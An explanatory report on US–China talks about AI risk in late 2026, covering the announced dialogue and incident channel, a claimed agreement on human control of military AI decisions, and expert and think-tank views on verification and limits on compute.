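The United States and China are talking about AI risks, but neither has publicly proposed a shared limit on compute. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting incidents. China's government confirmed both the next day but called the first an AI dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November.

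In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. Later that month, Trump and Xi met in China. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. It is unclear whether officials held the formal session planned for November.

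Even the incident channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each country must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticised the H200 approvals, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a limit based on the computing capacity each country already has.

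IFP has suggested, as a modest next step, that the two governments use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. The MIRI draft proposes six stages, with a communication channel in the second and limits on training taking effect only in the fourth. Meanwhile, the United States has kept tightening its own controls, and it published its rule on renting chips in the same month as the Trump–Xi meeting.
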